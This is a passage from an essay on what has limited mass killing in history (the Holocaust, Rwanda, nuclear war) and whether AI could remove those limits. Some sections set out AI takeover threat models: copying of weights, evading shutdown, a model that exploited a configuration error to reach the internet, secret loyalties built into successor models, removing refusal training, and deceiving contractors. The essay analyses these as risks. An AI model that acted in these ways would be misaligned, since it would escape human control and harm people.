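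Caplan argues that a totalitarian state has trouble producing loyal successors while freer countries exist. To keep up with its rivals, it must let its future leaders learn about the outside world, and what they learn may destroy their faith in the system. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals and no outside world to hide. On Econlib (2008), Caplan recalled giving a 5 percent chance that one would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand, a number he admits involves guesswork. Such a government might kill relatively few people, but it would still be a takeover if nobody could ever remove it.

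### What would count as death for an AI

An AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training produces. The weights do not age, and anyone with access to the files that store them can copy them. Destroying one copy leaves the others intact, so a model has no natural lifespan that would interrupt a long campaign of killing.

Developers replace models quickly. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* described the safeguards for its new Astra model on 1 September 2026, and by mid-November the company had GPT-6.2 Astra. An AI adversary that depended on its developer might have only months before a newer model took over its work. But replacement is less final than death, because the developer can keep the old model's files and run them again. Replacement would also achieve little if the newer model had the same harmful aims, just as a dictator's death achieves little if his heir wants to continue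 his policies.

Hardware is a more serious constraint because, as the RAND study pointed out, an AI today depends on people to keep its data centres running. Spreading across many sites would protect it against the loss of some, but it would still need people to maintain the rest.

An AI might also face a succession problem. Most autocrats avoid naming a successor because the heir could gather enough support to remove them early. An AI that could build a more capable system would have a similar reason to hesitate, since the new system might have different aims and be strong enough to impose them. Human developers have not solved the problem of aligning an AI's aims with their own, and an AI might not have solved it either.

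An AI could run more copies of itself instead of building a stronger successor. The copies would start with the same aims, but those aims might diverge if the copies kept learning separately. If other developers or other AIs kept building stronger systems, an AI that refused to do so would fall behind, much like Caplan's totalitarian states. Without competitors, it could wait until it was confident in its successor. A struggle between an AI and its successor might be no safer for people than the Mongols' wars over who should rule.

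### Stopping a model

People can also deliberately shut down an AI, which is easier than removing a dictator. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company controls its most capable models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt a job. Output from its most capable research models also stops if the control system becomes unavailable, so a model could not keep producing output just by disabling that system.

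This is good evidence that OpenAI can quickly stop a model running on the company's own computers, provided that somebody notices a problem and gives the order. The shutdown would work even if the model was acting elsewhere over the internet, because it would still be running on OpenAI's machines. This matters because containment has failed before. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after one of them exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access.

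The 35 seconds do not apply to a copy of the weights on somebody else's computers. OpenAI's system could not stop a copy that had been stolen or that a model had sent out. People would have to find every such copy before they could stop them all. Halting a model also would not undo what it had already done, such as starting other programs on outside machines.

### A dead ruler's machines

An AI-armed ruler would still grow old and die. The consequences would depend on whom or what the AI systems obeyed afterward. An heir who inherited them could stop the killing, as Stalin's successors could. But AI might also make it safer for a ruler to name an heir, because guards that obeyed only the ruler would not defect to the heir while the ruler was alive. A ruler who could choose an heir openly and train that person for years might get one who shared his aims.

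The ruler might also order the systems to pursue a fixed purpose after his death. Then there might be no insider like Beria, who had both a reason to change the policy and the power to do it. The people who maintained the systems might be able to alter the orders, unless the ruler had locked them out. An order to destroy every threat to the regime could keep the systems killing indefinitely, whereas an order to exterminate one people would end when all of them were dead.

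## The need for soldiers and workers to obey

A mass killing often continues after the ruler dies because other people carry it on, but the ruler could not have started it without them. Political thinkers have long argued that every government depends on such cooperation, which suggests that soldiers, guards and railway workers could stop a mass killing by refusing to take part. In practice, killers have usually found enough people to obey them, and in the 1940s technology sharply reduced the number they needed at the scene.

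### The theory that rulers depend on cooperation

In his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, written around 1550, the French writer Étienne de La Boétie asked why millions of people obey a single man who is often weaker than they are. He answered that a tyrant has only the power his subjects give him, and that he will fall without a fight if they stop serving him. La Boétie argued that they keep serving because five or six people close to the tyrant profit from his rule, six hundred more profit from those five or six, and six thousand profit from the six hundred.

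The philosopher David Hume made a narrower argument in 1741. He wrote that the governed are always stronger than their governors, so rulers depend on opinion. A sultan of Egypt might drive his harmless subjects like animals, but he had to persuade his soldiers, the mamluks. In 1973 the American political scientist Gene Sharp turned the idea into a strategy for nonviolent resistance. He listed what rulers need, including labour, skills, money and the means to punish people, and argued that each comes from people who can withhold it.

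Hume's version applies best to mass killing. Victims can't stop a massacre by withdrawing their labour if the killers want them dead more than they want the work. The people who might stop it are the killers and those who supply, transport and guard for them.

### The policemen who could refuse

About three quarters or more of the people who would die in the Holocaust were still alive in mid-March 1942, and about the same share were dead eleven months later. Browning (1991), in *One Day in Jozefow*, asked where Germany found the men for the killing while it was fighting for survival in Russia, and concluded that it took almost no soldiers from the front. The death camps had small staffs, and most of the men who emptied the ghettos were German policemen or recruits from Soviet prisoner-of-war camps.

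Reserve Police Battalion 101, one of these units, had about 500 men. Most were dockers, lorry drivers and other workers from Hamburg whom the army considered too old for the front. Their average age was 39, and only about a quarter belonged to the Nazi Party.

On 13 July 1942 their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, assembled them outside the Polish village of Józefów, where about 1,800 Jews lived. He told them, in tears, that they had to send the young Jewish men to a labour camp and shoot the other Jews. He then offered to excuse any of the older policemen who did not feel up to it. One policeman stepped forward, and ten or twelve others followed. During the day more policemen asked to stop, hid among the trucks or deliberately missed. Most kept shooting until evening, by which time they had killed about 1,500 people.

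In *Ordinary Men* (2024), a chapter reprinted from his book on the battalion, Browning estimates that perhaps 10 percent of the men, and certainly no more than 20 percent, did not become killers. Their punishment was mild. One man got extra guard duty and no promotion. A lieutenant who openly refused to take part was sent home at his own request and later promoted. In hundreds of trials after the war, no defendant or lawyer could document a case in which someone who refused to kill unarmed civilians received the terrible punishment that defendants said they had feared.

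The refusals saved nobody at Józefów. Browning concludes that Trapp's offer "did not matter", because the battalion still killed the people it had orders to kill. According to The Holocaust Chronicle, by the end of 1943 the battalion and other police units had shot 38,000 people, and the battalion had helped deport another 45,000 to the Treblinka death camp. Letting a few men stand aside may have made the unit more effective, since officers could choose willing men for later shootings and had no mutiny to deal with.

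Most of this evidence comes from 210 former members of the battalion whom investigators questioned in the 1960s and early 1970s. They had reason to lie, and many said they had not heard Trapp's offer or couldn't remember it. Browning also knows of no other commander who made such an open offer. We therefore can't infer from this battalion how many men would have refused elsewhere, but it does show that a unit could still carry out all of its killings when a tenth of its men did not take part.

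### Counting the killers in Rwanda

Far more people carried out the Rwandan genocide of 1994. Officials in the government that took power afterwards spoke of three million perpetrators, which would have been roughly every Hutu adult, while some outside observers suggested tens of thousands. Straus (2004), in *How many perpetrators were there in the Rwandan genocide?*, estimated the number from interviews with convicted killers, counting anyone who joined an attack meant to kill or seriously injure civilians, even if they did not strike a blow.

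Straus interviewed 210 prisoners in 15 prisons, choosing them at random where he could. All had confessed and been sentenced, so they had less to gain by lying. He asked how many people took part in their attack and how many communities those people came from. On average, an attack included 22 people from a single *cellule*, the smallest unit of local government.

He judged that genocide had taken place in 133 of Rwanda's communes, with about 44 cellules in each, or 5,852 cellules. At 22 perpetrators per cellule, that gave 128,744 perpetrators. But the groups changed from day to day, so he raised the figure to between 30 and 35 people per cellule over the whole genocide. He then added 10,000 soldiers and militiamen and subtracted a small number for places with fewer attacks, which gave a total of between 175,000 and 210,000 perpetrators.

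The increase from 22 to 30 or 35 is the weakest step, because Straus had no systematic way to calculate it and relied on his own judgment. He checked his estimate against the number of people in prison accused of genocide, which was about 110,000. Courts were acquitting 19 percent of those they tried, which implied that about 89,000 of the prisoners were guilty. If a similar number of perpetrators had died, fled or escaped arrest, the total would be close to his estimate.

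By this count, 14 to 17 percent of Hutu men between 18 and 54 took part in the genocide. That is a very large number of killers, but about five in six men did not take part, and at least half a million people were still killed.

Most of the perpetrators may not have been essential. The prisoners admitted to an average of 0.7 killings each. As an illustration, Straus supposed that 180,000 ordinary participants killed at that rate alongside 20,000 soldiers, militiamen and zealots. The ordinary participants would then account for about a quarter of 500,000 deaths, and the smaller group for the rest, at nearly 19 each. However, prisoners had an obvious reason to understate their own killings. The economist Thorsten Rogall, who uses a higher toll of about 800,000, argues that so many people could not have died in about 100 days without mass participation. Even if the smaller group did most of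 the killing, it may have needed the others, since someone who killed nobody could still surround a house, guard a road or search a field.

### Fewer killers at the scene

Shooting people at close range distressed many of the men who did it. Auschwitz Memorial's *The Einsatzgruppen* explains that the SS, the Nazi organisation in charge of the killing, began using gas vans because some of its men and some policemen found shooting women and small children too hard. Browning's *Evidence for the Implementation of the Final Solution* cites an inspector's report of May 1942 that the men operating the vans also suffered "enormous emotional and health injuries".

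The strain changed the methods more than it reduced the killing. Germany continued the mass shootings. In December 1942 Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, reported to Hitler that his forces had executed 363,211 Jews in four months in Ukraine, southern Russia and the Białystok region. At the death camps, a small group of men could kill whole trainloads of people without shooting most of them.

Treblinka had 25 to 35 German staff and a guard unit of 90 to 150 auxiliaries, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's encyclopedia article *Treblinka*. They murdered about 925,000 Jews between July 1942 and September 1943. Another museum page puts the number of victims at the camp between 870,000 and 925,000.

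The table compares the number of victims with the number of perpetrators in each case.

| Case | Victims | Perpetrators | Victims per perpetrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda, 1994 | 500,000–800,000 | 175,000–210,000 | 2.4–4.6 |
| Police Battalion 101, shootings and deportations | 83,000 | about 500 | about 170 |
| Treblinka | 870,000–925,000 | 115–185 | 4,700–8,000 |

These ratios measure different things. Human Rights Watch warns that no simple formula connects the number of killers to the number of victims in Rwanda, where one soldier with a machine gun might kill hundreds of people and a whole group with clubs might kill one. The figure for the battalion is too high because other police units helped with the shootings. The figure for Treblinka leaves out everyone who brought the victims there.

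Gas greatly reduced the number of killers at the camp, but Germany still needed thousands of people to round up and transport the victims. Battalion 101 helped send 45,000 people to Treblinka, or about 90 for each of its men. If the rest of the deportations had needed policemen at the same rate, emptying the ghettos would have taken roughly 10,000 men, and the ratio for the whole operation would fall to about 90 victims per perpetrator. This still leaves out the railway workers and the auxiliaries who worked beside the police.

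The work inside Treblinka also relied on forced labour. Jewish prisoners had to unload the trains, sort belongings and remove bodies, and the guards regularly killed them and replaced them with new arrivals. In August 1943, believing that the SS would soon close the camp and kill them all, the prisoners seized weapons and revolted. More than 300 escaped, but the Germans caught and killed about two thirds of them. By then the SS had already murdered nearly all of the camp's victims. La Boétie argued that subjects could bring down a tyrant by ceasing to serve, but at Treblinka the guards would kill a prisoner who stopped working and replace him with someone from the next train.

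### When refusal saved lives

In Denmark, by contrast, refusal to cooperate helped most Jews escape in 1943. German police began rounding up the country's Jews on the night of 1 October, but many had already gone into hiding after a German diplomat, Georg Duckwitz, leaked the plan. The Danish police mostly refused to help, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum (USHMM). They would not let the Germans force their way into Jewish homes, and some ignored Jews they found in hiding. In just over three weeks, Danes ferried more than 7,000 Jews to neutral Sweden. The Germans caught about 500, according to USHMM's *Rescue of Danish Jews, fall 1943*.

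Denmark's Jews had advantages that most others lacked. There were few of them, and a safe country willing to take them in was a short boat trip away. The Danish police's refusal to help the occupiers therefore can't explain the whole difference in death toll from the Netherlands, where the police did help. But without that refusal, many more Danish Jews would probably have died before they could reach a boat.

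Bulgaria, a German ally, obeyed Germany only in part. In early 1943 its government agreed to hand over 20,000 Jews, including about 8,000 from the capital, Sofia. USHMM's *Bulgaria* describes how Dimitar Peshev, the deputy speaker of parliament and a member of the ruling party, persuaded the tsar to delay deportations from Bulgaria itself. Peshev lost his post after trying to have parliament condemn the policy. Protests continued, with support from a leader of the Bulgarian Orthodox Church, and in May the tsar cancelled the deportations. Yad Vashem's *The Courage to Defy* puts the number of Jews who survived at about 48,000. The government still drove nearly 20,000 of them out of Sofia and put the men to forced labour.

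In March, however, Bulgarian soldiers and police had rounded up 11,343 Jews in the parts of Greece and Yugoslavia that Bulgaria occupied and handed them over to Germany. Almost all died at Treblinka. Few influential Bulgarians had objected in time to save them. Bulgarians' refusal to deport Jews protected people they saw as fellow citizens, but not foreigners.

Germans also protested when the victims were their own relatives. Clemens August von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, publicly condemned the murder of disabled patients in 1941, and Hitler officially ended the programme that August. The killing continued less openly, through starvation and drugs. The suspension left experienced killers without work, and the SS sent dozens of them to the new death camps, where they helped murder Polish Jews. Most of the German officials at Treblinka came from this programme.

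Scattered refusals did little, because commanders could work around them. Refusal saved many more people when it came from those whose help was hard to replace, such as a national police force or an ally's government, and when the victims had somewhere to go. The need for obedience was a weak limit on the murder of a despised minority, but it probably gave much more protection to groups the killers regarded as their own.

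The need for obedience should be the strongest limit on an order to kill all of humanity, because the victims would include the killers' own children. No perpetrator has given such an order, and it is hard to imagine an army that would carry it out. The need for obedience explains little about why the worst genocides stopped where they did, but it is a good reason to think that no human army would ever have gone on to kill everyone.

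### Replacing the enforcers

Machines could remove that protection. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, argues that even dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers, and that this dependence spreads power through society. The report considers AI systems that surpass the best human experts at skills useful for seizing power, including weapons design, cyberattack and strategic planning, and assumes that these systems could control robots capable of replacing soldiers and manual workers. It describes three ways such systems could make a coup easier.

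A leader could build an AI workforce that openly obeys one person. A president might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots follow presidential orders, and their makers might leave it unclear what the robots should do if an order is illegal. In a war or emergency, officials might deploy them before anyone had settled the question.

The loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company might have its systems build a hidden loyalty into their successors, which would pass it on to the next generation. Years later, a military might buy robots that passed its safety tests but would later obey the company's head.

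A small group might also keep the best AI for itself and use it to hack a military's robots or secretly build its own weapons. Forethought notes that past coups succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, so a coup would not require a fully automated army.

After taking power, the new ruler could replace striking workers with machines, and then replace the human supporters who had helped with the coup. The ruler would no longer need to reward anyone, which would end the chain of people who, in La Boétie's account, profit from a tyrant.

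In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei makes a similar argument about repression. Autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and there are often limits to how inhumane people are willing to be. An autocrat with AI would not face those limits. Amodei particularly worries about too few "fingers on the button", so that one person or a handful could operate an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation.

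Józefów suggests that the limits on what people are willing to do protect strangers less than Amodei's argument implies. Those limits have mattered more when rulers ordered troops to attack their own capital. In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. But when General Xu Qinxian refused in May 1989 to lead his army into Beijing against protesters, his superiors replaced him, and his troops took part in the massacre that followed.

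The danger that Forethought and Amodei describe is therefore greatest in coups and in attacks on a ruler's own people, where human refusal has been most useful. AI would make less difference to the murder of a hated minority, because people have often obeyed orders to carry it out. A ruler who wanted to kill nearly everyone would gain the most from AI, because no human army would be likely to help.

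### Whether AI systems would refuse

An AI soldier need not obey every order, since its makers could train it to refuse some. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says that people who seized power illegitimately have needed many others to cooperate, and asks Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands". It asks Claude to refuse to help with an illegitimate seizure of power, even if Anthropic makes the request, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

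The constitution limits how Claude can resist. Claude may refuse openly, as a conscientious objector would, but should not lie, sabotage its work or resist being retrained. This makes sense if an AI's judgment might be wrong, because people need to be able to correct it. But it also means that a ruler who controlled Anthropic could train the refusal out of the next version. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-purpose models, and the company says some of its specialised models do not fully fit it.

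Cullen O'Keefe and three fellow legal scholars argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that AI agents should obey the law even when their users order them to break it. They are especially concerned about agents working for governments. Without such a rule, they warn, officials could use AI "henchmen" to commit crimes that human employees might refuse to.

In 1940, the German judge Lothar Kreyssig told the justice minister that the killing of disabled patients was illegal, and he forbade hospitals to hand over people under his court's protection. The government forced him to retire, and the killing continued. One judge was easy to replace, but AI systems throughout a government that all refused to break the law would be much harder to bypass. They would offer no protection, however, if the ruler could rewrite the law or persuade the systems that an order was legal.

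Tests so far suggest that AI models can be more obedient than people. For a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Nils Köbis and colleagues had people give instructions to either a human or an AI agent in games where cheating paid. When told to cheat as much as possible in a dice game, human agents complied about 40 percent of the time and the AI models more than 90 percent. Warnings against cheating reduced the models' compliance, especially when they were specific and came with the request, but a ruler who wanted obedience would leave them out.

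Lying about dice is much less serious than murder, and the models in that experiment date from 2024. Companies put much more effort into training their models to refuse requests for violence. Still, anyone who has a model's files can undo that training. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 models that anyone can download and found that refusal depended largely on a single pattern in each model's internal activity. When they erased the pattern, the models complied with harmful requests they had previously refused.

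The men at Józefów made different choices, and their officers needed only the majority who would shoot. Copies of one AI model, however, are likely to make the same choice in the same situation. If a model reliably refused to fire on civilians, a commander could not assemble a firing squad from its more willing copies. But if the model obeyed, whether from the start or after one successful change to its training, there might be no refusers at all.

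Forethought recommends that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, and that outsiders check the models for secret loyalties. It also recommends that armies buy AI from several suppliers, so that a single flaw or hidden loyalty would not affect every weapon, and that no one person command enough military AI to seize power. Some of these safeguards would be hard for a leader to remove alone, but Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of them on the way to taking control.

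Armies may also not want AI soldiers that can refuse orders. Forethought notes that military AI now follows instructions, and human operators are responsible for ensuring that those instructions are legal. Officers might reasonably fear that a weapon would wrongly refuse an order during an attack. A weapon that never refused would be more predictable, but it would also carry out illegal orders.

### How much armies already depend on AI

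Armed forces have automated some of the work that leads up to killing, but people still give the orders. In the American and Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, the American military used Maven, an AI-based system from Palantir, to help it strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

People disagree about whether AI contributed to that strike. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, warnings that were ignored, and too much reliance on AI. Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly used Claude at the time. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

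A person who approves targets can act as a check only if they have enough time and information to doubt a target. The policemen at Józefów could see whom they were shooting, but an officer who sees only a location and a recommendation may have no reason to refuse, even if they would never knowingly attack a school. Automation can therefore weaken this check well before it replaces everyone who could refuse.

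### What an AI adversary would need from people

An AI adversary could staff its operations with copies of itself. A copy would not need pay, and it would probably not object to killing if the original did not. Armies have to train, reward and supervise their soldiers, and still get much less agreement from them.

Copies of an AI might still not all agree to turn against people. Amodei writes that models can show different personalities in different circumstances, so some copies might turn hostile while others kept doing what people asked. The hostile copies would have to hide from the others, persuade them or change their training. An AI that helped build its successors could also make them secretly loyal to itself, instead of to a company's head as in the case Forethought describes. A person who used such systems to stage a coup might succeed and then find that the army obeyed the AI.

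Until robots can do the work, an AI adversary would also need people to keep its machines running, as the RAND study stressed. The easiest way to get their help would be to pay them. Amodei points out that people already do a great deal for others they have never met. A technician who replaces a part in a data centre does not need to know who benefits from the repair, and most people would see nothing wrong with doing it.

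An AI could use deceit to get help that people would otherwise refuse. Browning describes officials who contributed to the Holocaust by scheduling trains, drafting laws or compiling lists, and who never saw a victim. Many of them knew roughly what they were part of, but the division of labour made it easier not to think about it. An AI could divide a project into even smaller jobs and give each to a different contractor, so that none knew the project's purpose. This would work better for building and supplying things than for open violence, which would quickly reveal that purpose.

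Threats are a less reliable way to make people obey. The prisoners at Treblinka worked under threat of death and revolted when they expected to die anyway. An AI that forced people to maintain its power stations would have to convince them that they would survive if they obeyed, and watch them closely, because a skilled worker can do a lot of damage.

A hostile AI would need less human help as robots improved. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with mass production. Robots still cannot do many of the jobs that people do. If they learn to, businesses will have a reason to buy them by the million, and a hostile AI could then take them over, as RAND warned.

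## How far and how fast killing could spread

Even perfectly obedient soldiers can kill only the people they can reach, and for most of history no army could reach more than a small part of the world. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Boulding used the term *loss-of-strength gradient* for the rate at which a country's military power declines with distance from its base. An army far from home uses men, food and fuel to get there and stay supplied, so it has less left to fight with.

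In the simplest version, a country with strength *a* at home has strength *a* − *cs* at a distance *s*, where *c* is the gradient. It can overpower a rival of strength *b* on the rival's ground only if *a* − *cs* is greater than *b*. A country with a strength of 100 that loses 10 for every 1,000 kilometres could defeat a rival of strength 60 up to 4,000 kilometres away. If better ships or railways halved the gradient, its range would double to 8,000 kilometres. A base nearer the enemy would also extend the range, because the loss would start from there.

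The gradient explains why a Roman war could not reach Australia, an example from Cirillo and Taleb. New transport can flatten it suddenly. Some 800 kilometres of ocean protected the Moriori for centuries, until Māori invaders crossed it in a European ship in 1835.

Boulding thought that cheap transport, aircraft and missiles had made the gradient much less important in the twentieth century. Kieran Webb, a scholar of strategy, replied in 2007 that air power had not replaced troops stationed close to the fighting. They may both be right, about different tasks. A missile can destroy a city on another continent in about half an hour, but hunting down scattered survivors would still take people or machines in the area.

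### Where the Holocaust reached

Nazi Germany wanted to kill every Jew in Europe, so the share it killed in each country is a rough measure of how much it was obstructed there. These estimates come from the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Jewish Losses during the Holocaust*, and the last column divides the deaths by the Jewish population beforehand.

| Country | Jews beforehand | Killed | Share killed |
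|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 3,350,000 | 2,770,000–3,000,000 | 83–90% |
| Netherlands | 140,000 | 102,000 | 73% |
| France | 300,000–330,000 | 73,000–74,000 | 22–25% |
| Italy | 58,000 | 7,900 | 13% |
| Denmark | 7,500 | 52–116 | about 1% |

Distance from Germany explains almost none of this. Denmark and the Netherlands both border Germany, but their death rates were very different. Once Germany controlled a country and its railways, an extra thousand kilometres made little difference. Greece was farther from the death camps than most of these countries, and by the same museum's estimates 82 to 91 percent of its Jews died.

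Jews far beyond the German lines were much more likely to survive. Only about 10 percent of Polish Jews survived, most of them in the Soviet Union, according to Yad Vashem. *Dem Holocaust entkommen*, an article that traces their routes, puts the number who survived in the unoccupied Soviet interior at about 230,000. Some had fled there. The Soviet authorities had deported others to labour camps, inadvertently saving their lives.

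Hollander (2011), in *Swords or Shields?*, argues that Germany killed a larger share of Jews where it ruled directly than where it worked through a local government. Collaborators supplied troops and goods and kept order with little German effort. Germany did not want to lose their help by quarreling over deportations, so they could stall or hand over only foreign Jews. Many of them were antisemites, and they protected Jews mainly when it served their own interests.

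Hungary is the best evidence for this. While it was a German ally with its own government, it lost 7.6 percent of the Jews in its territory. Germany occupied it in March 1944, fearing that it would change sides, and by the end of the war the Germans and their Hungarian helpers had killed or deported 81 percent of those who remained. Hollander's percentages include deportees who survived, so they are not death rates. Distance from Auschwitz cannot explain the increase, because it was the same before and after the occupation.

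The theory fits the Low Countries less well. The Dutch and Belgian governments both went into exile in 1940 and left civil servants in charge, yet about 74 percent of Jews in the Netherlands died, compared with 38 percent in Belgium. Griffioen and Zeller, in *The Netherlands*, attribute the gap largely to the German police, who ran the Dutch deportations almost without interference. After a general strike in Amsterdam in February 1941, the occupiers avoided open violence and relied on deception. They issued tens of thousands of temporary exemptions, then cancelled them one by one, so many people who might have hidden waited instead. In Belgium, violent round-ups prompted people to hide at once. More than 90 percent of Belgium's Jews were immigrants or refugees, and many had fled persecution before.

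French police arrested two thirds of the Jews deported from France, while Dutch police arrested a quarter of those deported from the Netherlands. Griffioen and Zeller conclude that the collaborating Vichy government at first enabled Germany to deport more people than it could have alone. But from October 1942, after protests by the churches and pressure from the United States, Vichy refused to continue large-scale arrests.

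Uncooperative police and a short crossing to Sweden helped Denmark's Jews, but USHMM also points to a light occupation, a largely independent government until August 1943, and a German military that did little to stop the boats. Of the 470 Jews the Germans deported, all but 51 survived, largely because Danish officials kept pressing Germany about them.

In Italy, too, control mattered more than distance. Thousands of Jews escaped from German-held areas to the Italian-occupied zones of France, Greece and Yugoslavia, where they were fairly safe until Italy left the war in September 1943. After Germany occupied Rome, the Italian police took no part in the round-ups there, and USHMM estimates that at least ten Jews went into hiding for each one caught. In *The Italian executioners*, Levis Sullam (2016) gives a less favourable picture of the country as a whole, describing how Fascist propaganda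 supported the arrests and counting 8,869 people deported, more than a quarter of the Jews then present.

Historians still disagree about how much the Dutch landscape affected Jews' chances of survival. Hans Blom, a Dutch historian, pointed out that the Netherlands had few forests to hide in and bordered only Germany, occupied Belgium and the sea. Griffioen and Zeller doubt that this was decisive, since 200,000 to 300,000 Dutch men later hid from forced labour. Croes (2006) answers in *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* that better terrain might still have saved Jews who found nobody to take them in.

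His own evidence, though, suggests a more local cause. Croes and his colleague Peter Tammes compared wartime registration lists for 126,619 Jews with a register of the dead. About 20 percent survived in the province of Drenthe and 51 percent in Utrecht. Survival differed even between neighbouring towns, at 19 percent in Winterswijk and 59 percent in Aalten. Croes thinks historians should look more closely at how well the German security police in each district hunted for people in hiding.

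Those police knew whom to look for because in early 1941 the occupiers had ordered everyone with a Jewish grandparent to register, and hardly anyone is known to have refused. Blom considered the thorough Dutch population registers and hard-to-forge identity cards the most important reason so few Jews survived. A good list of names and addresses could make people easy to find even in a country of nine million.

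### Fifteen thousand deaths a day

Wherever Germany had the lists and the trains, it killed extremely fast. Lewi Stone, a mathematical biologist, measured the speed in a 2019 study, which he summarised in *Quantifying the Holocaust* in The Conversation. He used railway records that the historian Yitzhak Arad had compiled on about 480 trains from some 400 Jewish communities in Poland. Almost everyone on board died within hours of reaching a death camp, so the passenger numbers are a close estimate of daily deaths.

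Stone found that Germany murdered nearly 1.5 million Jews in 100 days from late July 1942, or about 15,000 a day. Live Science's *1.32 Million Jews Were Killed in Just Three Months During the Holocaust* attributes a little over a million of these deaths to Treblinka, Belzec and Sobibor, about 301,000 to shootings by death squads, and about 91,000 to Auschwitz. The killing then slowed, while Germany still had the means to continue, because hardly any Jews were left alive in the area.

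Stone puts the Rwandan genocide at about 8,000 deaths a day over a similar period and concludes that the Holocaust at its peak was nearly twice as fast. Christopher Browning, the historian of Police Battalion 101, agreed with him about the peak, but told Live Science that Rwanda's rate was higher than the Holocaust's average over its four main years. The comparison of peaks is less certain than either man suggests, because the killing in Rwanda was also uneven. If half of 800,000 victims died in the first three weeks, the rate in those weeks was about 19,000 a day. Most of the killers had only machetes, clubs and other simple weapons, but they lived close to their victims, so they did not need advanced technology to kill quickly.

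Neither genocide killed people at close to the rate needed to kill everyone. On the middle estimate of 73 million deaths, the Second World War killed about 33,000 people a day for six years. Today about 360,000 people are born each day and 170,000 die, so the population grows by 190,000. If a war that killed at that rate began tomorrow and had no effect on births, the world's population would keep growing throughout the war.

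Killing 8.2 billion people in six years would take about 3.7 million deaths a day. That is more than a hundred times the rate of the Second World War and about 250 times the rate Stone found for 1942. Births during those six years would raise the daily toll to about 3.8 million.

A killer with more time could go more slowly. Killing everyone over fifty years would require about 550,000 deaths a day, assuming the surviving population kept growing at today's pace. That is still 17 times the rate of the Second World War. Few human rulers could expect to live long enough to finish such a campaign, but an AI adversary that did not age might.

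These averages also understate how hard it would be to kill everyone. Germany killed fastest where it had already forced people into ghettos, and it was still searching for those in hiding when the war ended. The last survivors of any extermination would be the best hidden and the most widely scattered. In Germany and Rwanda, the killers also came from a population much larger than the one they were trying to destroy. Anyone who set out to kill all of humanity would have no larger population to draw on, and would have to make up for the shortage of killers with weapons or machines.

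### How nuclear weapons moved the limit

In August 1945 a single aircraft flew some 2,500 kilometres and dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. The bomb killed at least 70,000 people, more than twice the war's average daily death toll, and most of them died on the first day. Missiles later made it possible to do the same to hundreds of cities within hours.

Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could directly kill about 360 million people. That is roughly one person in twenty, a larger share of humanity than died in the Second World War, and most of them might die within days. Some 95 percent of people would still survive the explosions, because most of the world's towns and villages are not important enough for anyone to target.

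Cities burning in a nuclear war might send soot into the stratosphere, above the weather, where rain would not wash it out. The soot could stay there for years, blocking sunlight and ruining harvests even in countries that had taken no part in the war. In their worst case, Xia and colleagues assumed that 4,400 warheads would put 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. They used models of the climate, crops and fisheries to estimate how many people each country could still feed if countries stopped trading food. They estimated that more than 5 billion people would starve by the end of the second year. For a war between India and Pakistan, their highest estimate was about 2.5 billion.

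If the estimate for the larger war is right, that war would kill most of humanity and be the first human catastrophe whose death toll was not bounded. It would still fall well short of extinction. In the same models, Australia and New Zealand could still feed their own people, so the distance that kept Australia out of Rome's wars would partly protect it from this one too. RAND also expected survivors even if every warhead were used.

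The amount of soot is the weakest part of the estimate. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated fires from a war between India and Pakistan and found that far less soot would rise high enough to last. Alan Robock, one of Xia's co-authors, and other critics replied that Reisner's team had modelled an American suburb, which has much less to burn than a dense South Asian city. Both sides could be right about the places they modelled. If so, the death toll would depend heavily on which targets the attackers chose.

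The most thorough recent review is the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which the US Congress requested. It gives no death toll. Its committee did no modelling of its own and left out radioactive fallout. The review found that fires and their emissions were among the most uncertain steps between a nuclear explosion and a famine. Researchers know little about how much of a modern city would burn, how rubble burns, how high the smoke would climb or how much soot rain would remove as it rose. Old records of burning cities may be a poor guide, because building materials and fire safety have changed.

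The committee also criticised researchers' choice of war scenarios. Many earlier studies assumed tens of thousands of large warheads, far more than exist today, and some assumed that a country would fire its whole arsenal, when about half is more likely. The committee's own largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, less than half the number in Xia's worst case.

However, halving the number of warheads would reduce the famine by less than half. The committee notes that once the smoke is thick enough, adding more may darken the ground only a little further. Similarly, in Xia's results, nearly half as many people starve with 47 million tonnes of soot as in the worst case, which has more than three times as much soot. So although the criticism is a good reason to doubt the figure of 5 billion, it is only weak evidence that the famine would be minor.

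Countries could lower the death toll by sharing food, switching crops and slaughtering livestock to save grain, or raise it by hoarding what they had and fighting over the rest. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes scientists as divided over the climate effects, and they are likely to remain so for some time. A United Nations panel of 21 scientists began work in 2025 and is due to report in 2027.

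### What an AI adversary could reach

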